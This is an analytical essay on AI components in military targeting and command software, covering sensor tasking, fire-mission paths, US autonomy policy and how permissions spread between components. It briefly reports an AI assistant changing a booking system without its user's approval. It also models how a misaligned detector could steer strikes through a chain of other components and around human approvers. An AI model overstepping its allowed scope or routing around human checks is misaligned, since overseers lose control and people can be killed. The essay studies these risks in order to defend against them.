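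Developers have good reasons to let software task sensors without a person. A truck may disappear behind a hill within a minute, and pointing a camera at the wrong truck usually hurts nobody. According to Anduril's *Lattice SDK core concepts*, the company's first Sentry Towers ran computer vision on site to sort suspected threats without a human operator.

The rule that ranks the cues still affects which objects are identified. If the radar picks up 30 moving objects an hour and the camera needs three minutes for each, the camera can examine only 20, and the other ten remain unidentified on the map.

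A component that steers a camera can also create a false impression with true images. In a hypothetical example, a northern and a southern valley each contain ten missile launchers. A drone would find all ten in a valley if it spent the whole day there, and proportionally fewer in less time. If the component sends the drone north for 90 percent of the day and south for the rest, the map will show nine launchers in the north and one in the south. Every label is correct, and a second sensor would confirm each one. But officers using the map would probably aim most of their rockets north, and no recommender could propose strikes on the nine southern launchers that the drone missed.

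A map that showed when a sensor last covered each area would make this easier to notice. MSS Training Hub's *TM 40B FIRES*, a manual for artillery staff who use Maven, warns that "gaps in reporting do not indicate absence of targets." The manual is on an unofficial site and its authorship is unclear, but the advice is sound.

Some sensor tasks are also dangerous in themselves. A radar gives away its position when it transmits, so a task that switches it on at the wrong moment could get its crew killed.

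### Moving platforms

A movement order can list every turn a drone should make, or it can name a destination and leave the route to the drone's software. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) expect people to move from controlling machines to commanding them as the machines become more autonomous. In the Australian doctrine they cite, control mostly concerns carrying out orders, while command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. An AI component that gave goals to a group of drones would do some of a commander's work, but it could not bear the responsibility, which would stay with whoever deployed it.

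Movement affects later strikes even if the component has no access to weapons. A rocket launcher with a range of 70 kilometres can't hit a radar 80 kilometres away, but it can after driving 15 kilometres forward. If it drove the same distance back instead, it couldn't reach targets more than 55 kilometres ahead of its original position. The officer who later approves a strike can choose only among weapons that are within range, so whoever moves the launchers limits that officer's options.

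A movement order can also do damage in other ways. It can pull a drone away from the bridge it was watching, use up its fuel, or send it across a border and start a diplomatic crisis. An officer also can't undo a movement instantly, because a drone that has flown for 40 minutes needs about as long to fly back, even if its software accepts the cancellation at once, which Lattice does not guarantee.

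Orders for today's drones usually go to people, any of whom could notice a strange order. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper on command software and drones, counts three to six people behind a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone. They include a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

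Armies have strong reasons to replace many of these people with software. A drone that depends on a radio link may crash or drift off course when the enemy jams the link, and a force with thousands of drones may not have enough pilots. The paper says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything on its own, but also that Russia already fields "fully autonomous systems". These claims are hard to reconcile. The first is probably closer to the truth, since the paper describes Russia's V2U drone only as the nearest anyone has come to such a drone.

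### The digital path to a gun

The US Army automated much of the process of directing guns at targets long before it had Maven. Its Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) pairs targets with weapons and helps plan, coordinate and control fire missions. The Army's 2012 equipment handbook lists artillery, mortars, naval guns, attack helicopters and close air support among the weapons AFATDS coordinates.

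An article from the 1990s by ALSSA, a US military centre that develops procedures across the services, describes how the system handles one mission. A missile's path crosses an air corridor that aircraft are using, and the AFATDS operator sees an amber warning. If the operator presses "OK", AFATDS sends a request to the Army's liaison team at the air operations centre. A handshake icon appears there beside the target, and a member of the team approves or denies the request. After approval, the mission goes digitally to the firing unit.

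In this example two people see the mission before the firing unit does. But AFATDS also has "intervention point" rules, which determine where a mission stops for an operator to review it. Under the tightest central control, every request for fire goes through the brigade's fire support staff and the artillery battalion's fire direction centre. A unit that needs more speed can set the rules so that some missions pass without a review.

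Such settings matter most for targets that move quickly. An older article on the Federation of American Scientists website describes AFATDS as able to match weapons to tactical missiles such as Scuds "in seconds and without human intervention". The quotation refers to choosing the weapon, which a crew still had to fire. The article shows that the Army accepted automatic pairing for some targets decades ago, without any machine learning.

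Existing intervention rules in AFATDS could have new effects once an AI component can create missions. If the component's missions fell into a category that passes without review, the first person to see one would be a member of the battery's crew. Rules written for human observers calling in urgent targets would have given the component that much freedom without anyone deciding to do so. A command that connects AI to AFATDS should therefore review the intervention rules along with the AI's own permissions.

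How Maven connects to this path is not entirely clear. According to the manual on MSS Training Hub, Maven displays data from AFATDS but does not replace it, and the older system "remains authoritative", meaning it still processes fire missions. If so, a mission that starts in Maven still has to pass AFATDS's checks.

In Rozouvan's report for Janes, a Palantir representative gives an example of a more direct route to the weapon, in which the company's platform sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot then only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. The representative presents this as part of an automated strike "that works".

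Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence business, told Janes that a human remains in the loop and that the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds. Janes understood from Palantir that some European militaries are further ahead than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically.

These are a supplier's claims, and Rozouvan does not report an independent test or name a military that uses the full chain. As Palantir describes it, the customer limits the automation by choosing how much human involvement to keep. A command that says its AI only makes recommendations may therefore already have the technical connection for direct tasking.

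### What can stop a fire mission

Several barriers stand between a tasking message and its effect, and they work differently for a crewed rocket battery than for an uncrewed launcher that receives the same mission. The table assumes that the uncrewed launcher has no remote operator who must approve each shot.

| Barrier | Crewed battery | Uncrewed launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Rejects messages without valid credentials | The same |
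| Coordination checks | Compare the mission with air corridors and friendly positions | The same, if the mission takes the same route |
| Acceptance | The crew accepts or rejects the mission | Software accepts missions that meet its rules |
| Questions and refusal | The crew can ask for confirmation, delay or refuse | Only responses that developers have programmed |
| Weapon interlocks | A person completes the final steps to arm and fire | Software can complete them if it controls the interlocks |
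| Ammunition and range | Limit what the battery can hit and how often | The same |

Authentication protects against an enemy who forges a message, but not against an AI component that has valid credentials and sends a bad mission, because that message is genuine. Ammunition and range limit the damage, but they apply equally to good and bad targets.

Coordination checks help more, though mainly against particular errors. AFCEA reports that an AFATDS update used data from tracking devices on friendly vehicles to check more quickly that fire would not hit the Army's own forces. The developers planned further automated checks of this kind. But a check against friendly positions will not protect a school unless someone has also entered it as a place where the battery must not fire.

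The crew is the most flexible barrier, but it often has little information. A rocket crew may receive only coordinates, a type of ammunition and a time. It could not tell from these whether the target is a missile launcher or a crane. It could notice that the coordinates are close to friendly troops, or that the mission conflicts with an earlier order to cease fire.

People can also use what they know about the purpose of an operation. Hepworth and colleagues describe "mission command", in which a commander explains the intended result and subordinates use their initiative to achieve it. A crew that knows the plan is to capture a bridge may question a mission to destroy it. An uncrewed launcher would fire at the bridge unless someone had programmed it to compare missions with the plan.

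Crews are a stronger check on a misaligned AI when it tries to direct many weapons at once. Suppose each crew has a 10 percent chance of questioning a wrong mission. A single wrong mission would go unquestioned 90 percent of the time, but if the AI sends wrong missions to 20 crews and they judge them independently, the chance that no crew asks a question is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. A crew that does question its mission could alert the others with one phone call.

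This estimate is optimistic in two ways. The crews may not judge independently, because they could all be relying on the same false picture, and a warning comes too late for any crew that has already fired. Even so, 20 crews that can talk to one another are much harder to misuse than 20 launchers that accept the same credential.

The Army may remove some of these crews. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, started Project Agincourt, a plan for a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army then ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028. The term does not specify whether a remote operator would have to approve each shot, a requirement that would keep a human check on launchers with no crew inside.

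### Patriot in 2003

A weapon's crew is a weak safeguard if most of the decision to fire is automated. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

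On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

Patriot has a mode in which a crew member must order each launch and another in which the system fires on its own unless the crew stops it. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Crews were allowed to override the software, but with an apparent missile on the screen and a minute or less to act, they had little basis for doing so.

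The two Patriot shootdowns show that a crew can be present without being able to judge, although Patriot did not use a modern AI model and neither case involved a system with aims of its own. They also show why armies accept automatic modes. A real ballistic missile can arrive within minutes and may kill a crew that waits for certainty. That argument is much weaker for a truck parked on a road, where a delay might lose the chance to hit it but does not usually kill the people who are waiting.

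### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and prioritise those targets without making the weapon autonomous.

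The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from that review. For example, a system that automatically defends a base against a sudden or massed missile attack can be exempt if people supervise it and it does not target humans.

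*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by NOTUS, quotes a stronger Pentagon description of the policy, which says the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The definition of an autonomous weapon contradicts this, since it describes a weapon that needs no further human intervention. The Pentagon's statement is better supported where it assigns responsibility for lawful use to the operator and the chain of command, although someone can be responsible for a strike without having chosen the target.

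The truck with the missile launcher shows where the definition applies and where it becomes uncertain.

| What the AI component does | Who selects the target | Autonomous weapon under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Points an unarmed drone's camera at the truck | Nobody yet | No, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms |
| Proposes the truck to an officer, who approves the strike | The officer | No |
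| Sends a fire mission to a crewed battery, which fires | The component, unless the crew's decision counts as selection | Unclear |
| Sends a fire mission to an uncrewed launcher, which fires automatically | The component | Yes, if the software and launcher count as one system |

Recommenders and most sensor tasking therefore fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. This is true even if an officer approves 1,000 proposals in a row without reading them, because the definition depends on whether an operator intervenes, not on how much the operator knows.

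The crewed battery is a harder case. The crew members are operators, and their decision to fire is an intervention. But they did not choose the truck and may be unable to check what it is. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the component selected the target and the crew only engaged it. Another could answer that the system as a whole engaged nothing without a further human act.

Whether the directive covers the last case depends on whether the launcher and the software are reviewed as one system. The launcher fires at coordinates it receives but cannot select a target, and the software has no weapon of its own. Together they select and engage a target without an operator, which is what the directive describes.

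### Is Maven a weapon system?

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should close this gap by treating targeting software as a weapon system. According to the paper, people still apply the directive mainly to drones and munitions, although the important choices are moving into the software that directs them. It proposes counting as a weapon system any agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention, whether the agent runs inside a munition or in command software.

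Kraus reports that General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to help Ukraine, agreed wholeheartedly that Maven was a weapons system and added that "all this stuff will become automated." Another officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession.

The proposed definition would not clearly cover Maven as the Pentagon presents it, because a person still orders the strike. CSIS's paper says that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, and predicts that software will "soon" select and engage targets without an operator. Donahue's remark is an opinion about Maven's role in combat and does not change the software's legal status.

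The paper then goes much further than its own definition, saying that the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That wording could include a detector that labels trucks or a program that forecasts the weather for pilots, since either can lead to a kill. Hepworth and colleagues recognise this difficulty when they discuss AI that only describes a situation. Such a system can influence a commander's decision, but so can any other information the commander receives.

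There are also good reasons not to put all these systems under one rule. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. They distinguish systems that recommend targets from weapons that act on their own. A recommender can lead people to accept bad advice, which a test of an autonomous drone would not measure. Losing a radio link matters much more for a drone than for a program that writes recommendations in a command post.

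Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also favours more precise terms. It warns that people often confuse semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons and the newer idea of "agentic warfare". It calls for an update to the directive's definitions, not a complete replacement.

Classifying Maven as a whole would be a poor solution because Marines also use it to file routine reports, and putting those through a weapons review would make little sense. A more practical rule would apply to each connection that lets software send a task to a weapon. Reviewers would examine the component that creates the task, the people who can stop it and the machine that receives it as a single system. This rule would not cover software that only recommends actions, which would still need separate rules.

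### The dispute with Anthropic

The company that supplies an AI model can also limit how it is used. Anthropic's Claude models powered Maven's language functions, according to CSIS's explainer on the system. Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon had accepted, restricted the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance within the United States.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to add those words to its contract or remove the two restrictions. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which required contractors to remove Claude from products they used in Pentagon work. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

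In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) calls the Pentagon's actions unprecedented and coercive. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results by the time of CSIS's account. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

The dispute was partly about fully autonomous weapons, a use that nobody has publicly shown Claude to have in Maven. The publicly described functions of Maven's language models need only read and recommend permissions, so a ban on such weapons would not affect most of them. The ban would matter if someone connected a Claude-based component to a weapon and removed the approval step.

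"Any lawful use" would leave the supplier with no limit of its own, though the law would still prohibit some uses. Autonomous weapons can be lawful, and the Pentagon writes the directive that governs their approval. One argument for this arrangement is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. The objection is that the Pentagon would be the only one enforcing rules it can change.

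Anthropic's terms would also have been hard to enforce technically. A model may be unable to detect whether its output goes to an officer's screen or straight to a launcher, and a supplier may not see how a classified system uses its model. The terms could still have deterred Pentagon lawyers and contractors from letting a model's output go straight to a launcher.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, further reduced the suppliers' power. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reports that it bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed. Commanders can then rely on keeping a model throughout an operation, even if there is a contract dispute. But the supplier also loses a way to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous, so the military needs its own reliable way to stop it.

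### Changes to the directive and the law

NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it annually after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid revision if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

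The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of mid-November, no revised directive is publicly known, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. The 2023 directive therefore remains the best guide, but it may not describe the Pentagon's current practice.

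Congress has so far mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the directive's requirements, but does not ban autonomous weapons.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the act for fiscal 2027 would go further. According to Liang, it would require that people can supervise the systems it covers, intervene or shut them down, and return to manual control. The systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also prohibit using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

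Some of these requirements would directly affect the weapons' software. A strike drone that rejected every cancellation after starting a task, as the drone in Anduril's sample code does, would probably not meet a requirement that people be able to intervene. The rule on records could help investigators find out whether a person or a program chose a target. The draft deals with military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it might also apply to recommenders, depending on how the final text defines the systems it covers.

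The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons. The House version gives the Pentagon more freedom, mainly telling it to consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act is a separate proposal and has not become law. The Senate committee based its text mostly on a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and took large parts of another by Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam.

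Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) describes the status of the authorisation act on 17 November. The House had passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, but an attempt to open debate in the Senate had failed. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise that both chambers could still pass before the end of the year. If Congress does not enact it by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and work starts again under Democratic majorities, with Reed in line to chair the Senate committee.

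## How separate permissions add up

A weapons review of an uncrewed rocket battery would probably cover the program that sends it fire missions, but it might not cover a detector two steps earlier whose labels influence which missions the program sends. A component's effective permission is everything it can do, including what it can cause other components and people to do. This can be much wider than the permissions anyone has given it directly.

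The scoped permissions that Palantir offers for agents limit an agent's direct access, but not what other programs and people do with its output.

### A chain of three components

Suppose a command post connects three components to an uncrewed rocket battery:

- A is a detector that can read the shared picture and publish to it.
- B is an assistant that recommends strikes on targets in the picture.
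- C is a program that turns approved recommendations into fire missions.

A → shared picture → B → fires officer → C → battery

Each component has only the permissions it needs. A reviewer who looked down the battery's column in the access matrix would find C but not A. The table shows what A can still cause, whether by mistake or because it is misaligned.

| What A does | With the officer between B and C | With no approval step |
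|---|---|---|
| Labels a crane as a missile launcher | The battery fires if B proposes the strike and the officer approves it | The battery fires if B proposes the strike |
| Deletes the outline of a school next to a real launcher | The officer sees a proposal with no school on the map | The battery fires if B proposes the strike |
| Deletes the marker of a real launcher | B proposes nothing, so the officer has nothing to approve | B proposes nothing |

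Without the approval step, A nearly has task permission over the battery. A can cause a strike at a place it chooses, provided B would propose one there, but it can't choose the weapon or the exact moment.

How much the approval step helps with the mislabelled crane depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose B proposes a strike for 80 percent of false labels and the officer rejects half of those proposals (both numbers are invented). One false label then leads to a strike 40 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent without the officer. If A publishes five false labels and the officer judges each proposal separately, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 92 percent.

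If the officer disconnects A after the first rejection, the chance that at least one of A's false labels leads to a strike never rises above 50 percent, however many labels A publishes, because each false label that reaches the officer is equally likely to end in a strike or in A's removal. This limit holds only if the officer can trace the rejected proposal back to A's label. An officer who sees only B's recommendation might disconnect B and leave A running.

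### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form a computer can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would save debugging notes. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to collect statistics, so it let the compiler write to files in the compiler's directory, which also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file for the notes, the compiler overwrote the records.

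The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler could not specify that it was saving the notes with the user's rights and the statistics with its own. Tymshare then added a way to switch between the two sets of rights, but some programs turned out to need more than two sources of authority.

Hardy preferred a design based on "capabilities", which are references that both identify an object and carry the right to use it. Users would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

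In the command post, C could become a confused deputy if it had a permanent right to task the battery. Anyone who could get a recommendation marked as approved could use that right. With capabilities, C would have no right of its own. The officer's approval would give it the right to send one mission against one target within, say, ten minutes. Without the officer, C could not task the battery until someone deliberately gave it authority from another source.

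However, capabilities do not protect against false information. If the officer believes A's label, the officer will give C a valid right to fire at a crane. Unlike Tymshare's compiler, which used the wrong authority, everyone here would be using the right authority but acting on false information.

### Following rights through a network

Analysts can trace how rights might spread before anyone passes them on. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) observed in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* that simple protection rules can interact in extremely complex ways, which informal arguments often miss. Their work led to the take-grant model, which Bishop (1988) describes in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*.

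The model represents a system as a graph. Each program, file or machine is a point, and an arrow from X to Y lists X's rights over Y. Four rules can change the graph:

- **Take:** if X has the "take" right over Y, X can copy any right that Y has.
- **Grant:** if X has the "grant" right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has.
- **Create:** X can create a new point and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** X can give up its own rights over Y.

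Suppose a maintenance agent manages the credentials of every program in the command post. In the model, it has the take right over C and the grant right over A. It can copy C's right to task the battery and give that right to A. A could then task the battery, even though no officer had decided that it should.

Rights can also move against the direction of an arrow. Bishop shows that if two active programs cooperate, a take or grant right between them lets them pass other rights in both directions. For example, if the maintenance agent and C ran on the same misaligned model and cooperated, the agent's take right over C could also let C obtain the agent's rights.

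A computer can check whether a particular right could ever reach a particular component, and the time this check takes is proportional to the size of the graph.

But A needs no new rights to influence the battery. Bishop adds "de facto" rules for the movement of information, for example when someone shows a colleague a document that the colleague has no right to open. If A can write to an object that B can read, information can pass from A to B. Steps like this form a path from A to C through the shared picture and B's recommendations.

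Bishop assumes that information moves wherever a path exists. In a command network where most programs use one shared picture, this assumption would connect almost every weapon to almost every component that publishes information. Listing these connections would be a useful start, but reviewers would still need to find out which paths pass through a person or program that checks the information.

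### Why there is no general test

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked more broadly whether an access matrix and the rules for changing it could ever let a certain right leak to a subject that should not have it. They called a system "safe" if this could not happen. Each rule in their model checks whether certain rights are present and then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. They proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is safe.

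Roughly speaking, this is because someone could write simple rules that make the matrix carry out any program step by step, with the right leaking only if the program finishes. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will finish, so none can determine for every matrix whether the right will leak.

This still leaves some hope for command software because, as Harrison and colleagues point out, someone could still prove a particular system safe. They also give a procedure for checking safety that works when each rule makes only one change to the matrix, although they admit that such systems are not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither was in the main proof.

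A command can also make its own system easier to check by preventing anyone from adding components or assets during an operation. The matrix then has a limited number of possible states, and a computer could in principle search them all. AI agents that create sub-agents remove that limit unless the command caps the number of sub-agents.

A proof that no right can leak would not reduce A's influence, because A can cause a strike through the chain to the battery without any entry in the matrix changing.

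### The Army's September 2025 memo

All of these methods require a command to know who has access to what. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, wrote in an internal memo, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing" (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*).

According to the memo, any authorised user could reach every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what they did. Outside companies' applications were also running without an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that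 Chiulli saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already addressed the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Even if that was true, it would not settle the memo's concerns, which were about the whole network and the applications on it. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

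The memo was about human users, but the same flaw might have given an AI agent running under any user's identity access to everything. Almost every cell in the access matrix would have contained a right, and checking an agent's own settings would have revealed little about what it could access.

The Army has since described more specific safeguards. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it joins the network. During recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it. This is better evidence of progress than the 2025 replies, though it still comes from Army officials.

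Checking each application separately cannot show what several can do together. NGC2 has more than 40 applications, so there are at least 1,560 ways for one to affect another directly. Quarantining one application may not be enough either. If the software quarantined A after A had labelled the crane, B could still use the label to recommend a strike unless someone removed it.

Security researchers have studied a related problem with secret data. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) presents a method for checking whether an attacker could move data improperly through a network of individually approved computers. In the simplest case, the computing time grows in proportion to the number of computers and links. The Army could use similar methods to look for paths from publishing to firing, but it would need an accurate list of the connections.

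### Advice on AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers both confused deputies and agents that trust one another too readily. Security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published it jointly in the spring of 2026. The US agencies were CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and the NSA, the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency.

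The agencies recommend giving the roles of "Reader", "Orchestrator" and "Actuator" to separate agents and setting time limits on any rights the agents pass to one another. Software should check an agent's permission at every request, since a decision made at start-up may be out of date. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and people should decide which actions need human approval.

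Separate roles would not fix the chain in the command post, because A, B and C already have separate roles. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend both human approval and agreement among several agents. But agents that all rely on A's label would probably agree that the crane is a launcher. The agencies also recommend checking critical outputs against multiple sources, which would help more if those sources did not depend on A.

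The agencies also advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The advice is not binding, but the Pentagon's Agent Network goes against it by using agents for targeting, which is not a low-risk task even if commanders make every decision.

A Pentagon security official told Defense One that governing every agent would be nearly impossible, but also welcomed the chance to let people "build their own agents". Each new agent adds a row to the access matrix and perhaps new paths to a weapon. The agencies recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents and denying access to any agent outside it. A command could then reserve its closest reviews for registered agents with a path to a weapon, although that list would be long if every agent could publish to the shared picture.

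Agents also sometimes act outside their authorised scope. The agencies warn that agents may bypass instructions to achieve a goal. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an AI assistant that had made changes in a gym's booking system without its user's approval. Reviewers should therefore judge an agent by what its permissions allow rather than by its instructions.

### How permissions widen over time

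Tymshare's compiler worked correctly until someone gave it an extra permission. Command software can become unsafe in the same way, through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable.

An emergency is the most understandable reason to widen a permission. If the fires officer loses contact during an attack, a commander might let B task the battery directly for an hour. This could save the unit, but B would keep the permission after the officer returned unless someone remembered to remove it. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, but a commander could reasonably worry that one would expire in the middle of a fight. To address this, B could go back to recommending strikes when the hour was up, instead of losing all access.

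A command might also switch an approval step from manual to automatic because the step seems to add nothing. Suppose the officer has approved 500 proposals and all of them were good. The true share of bad proposals could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At the average pace of the American campaign against Iran, about 340 targets a day, that rate would mean about two bad strikes a day. The record would be even weaker evidence if the officer had missed some bad proposals.

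Sometimes the pressure comes from soldiers who need software they can use under fire. Axios reports that troops testing an early version of NGC2's tablet software repeatedly had to enter long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders persuaded the developers to let soldiers log in once, with other security checks running in the background. The change was sensible, but it makes those background checks more important, especially if an AI agent can act under a soldier's identity.

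Removing a permission is harder to justify in the moment than adding one, because a new permission solves a current problem, while removing an old one may break something a unit relies on. If a command made two temporary grants a week and forgot to withdraw one in ten, it would have about ten left over after a year. *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army's Battlefield Network Modernization Effort* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Army plans to give NGC2 to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. At the same rate, those 15 formations would accumulate more than 150 forgotten grants a year.

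Withdrawing the original grant may not be enough either. In the take-grant model, a component can give up its own rights, but it cannot take back a right it has passed on. If B had given its emergency access to another agent, that agent could still task the battery after B's permission was removed. The agencies therefore recommend recording each chain of grants, so that whoever withdraws a permission can find every component that received it.

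## Competing answers on which permission gives control of forces

People who agree on every detail of how command software works can still disagree about which permission lets an AI component control forces. There are four main answers. Officials, companies and critics have publicly defended parts of the first two. The other two are reconstructions, as are the numbered premises in all four. "Control" here means real authority, since no AI has formal authority.

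### Only tasks move forces

When the Pentagon launched Agent Network, the Department of War said that it "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision". Palantir takes a similar position. The company says its software does not make decisions about lethal force and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian news report based on Reuters. The reasoning behind such statements seems to be:

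1. Forces move or fire only when they receive a task.
2. A component without task permission cannot send one, so a person has to.
3. That person is free to reject any proposal.
4. Whoever is free to reject a proposal decides whether it goes ahead.

Under the task-only answer, an AI controls forces only if it holds task permission. International talks on autonomous weapons use roughly the same threshold. The UN describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", according to *This Week in Palantalk*, Banner and Backbone's newsletter about Palantir. An AI that can only recommend actions does not fit that description.

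Premise 4 is the weakest. The newsletter retells *The Intercept*'s account of a 2019 strike at Barisha, in which Maven's AI picked out a vehicle that human observers had overlooked and the ground commander ordered the attack. The commander could have ignored the flag, but without it there might have been no decision to make. Wei and Shu, who want a person to approve every consequential action, concede that someone can be in the loop and still lack control if an outside supplier effectively determines the options. The same seems true if the model determines them.

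A defender could reply that advisers have always influenced commanders without commanding anything. The law also treats the commander as the one who acts. *Palantalk*, a companion podcast to the newsletter Banner and Backbone, cites the statement in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual that the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons".

I think this reply settles who is responsible for a strike but not who controls it, because a person can be fully responsible for a choice that someone else effectively made.

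### Approvers who cannot check in time

Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said it is "almost impossible" for an operator with little time to meaningfully review hundreds of AI-selected targets for errors. IBTimes UK quotes her in *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

Witnesses at a hearing in Congress in September 2026 similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists speakers from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and three other organisations.

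Neither source goes as far as saying that the recommender then controls forces. That conclusion needs a further premise about what overloaded approvers do:

1. An approver who cannot judge a proposal does not really choose between it and the alternatives.
2. In a fast campaign, approvers cannot judge most proposals.
3. They approve most of the proposals they cannot judge.
4. The recommender therefore chooses most of the targets.

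Figures from GAO make premise 2 plausible. A targeting team from the 18th Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day during a real operation, and officials believed advanced AI tools could raise this to 5,000. GAO does not give the team's size, but if 20 people each worked 12 hours a day, the staff time available per target would fall from more than four hours to less than three minutes.

Premise 3 is more doubtful, because an officer who runs out of time can leave proposals unanswered. Suppose 100 strike proposals arrive in an hour and the officer can review 30. If the software drops the other 70, the command forgoes up to 70 strikes, but the AI gains no extra control. If the officer clicks "approve" on all 100, or the software treats unanswered proposals as approved, 70 strikes go ahead without review.

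Supporters of the rushed-approval answer can reply that officers are under pressure to keep up. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to IBTimes UK. An officer who let 70 percent of the proposals lapse might have to explain why. Even the other 30 percent, which the officer reads carefully, would probably be the ones the AI ranked highest.

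This reply is reasonable, but it means the answer depends on the command. Recommend permission gives an AI much more control where commanders reward a high number of strikes than where unread proposals expire.
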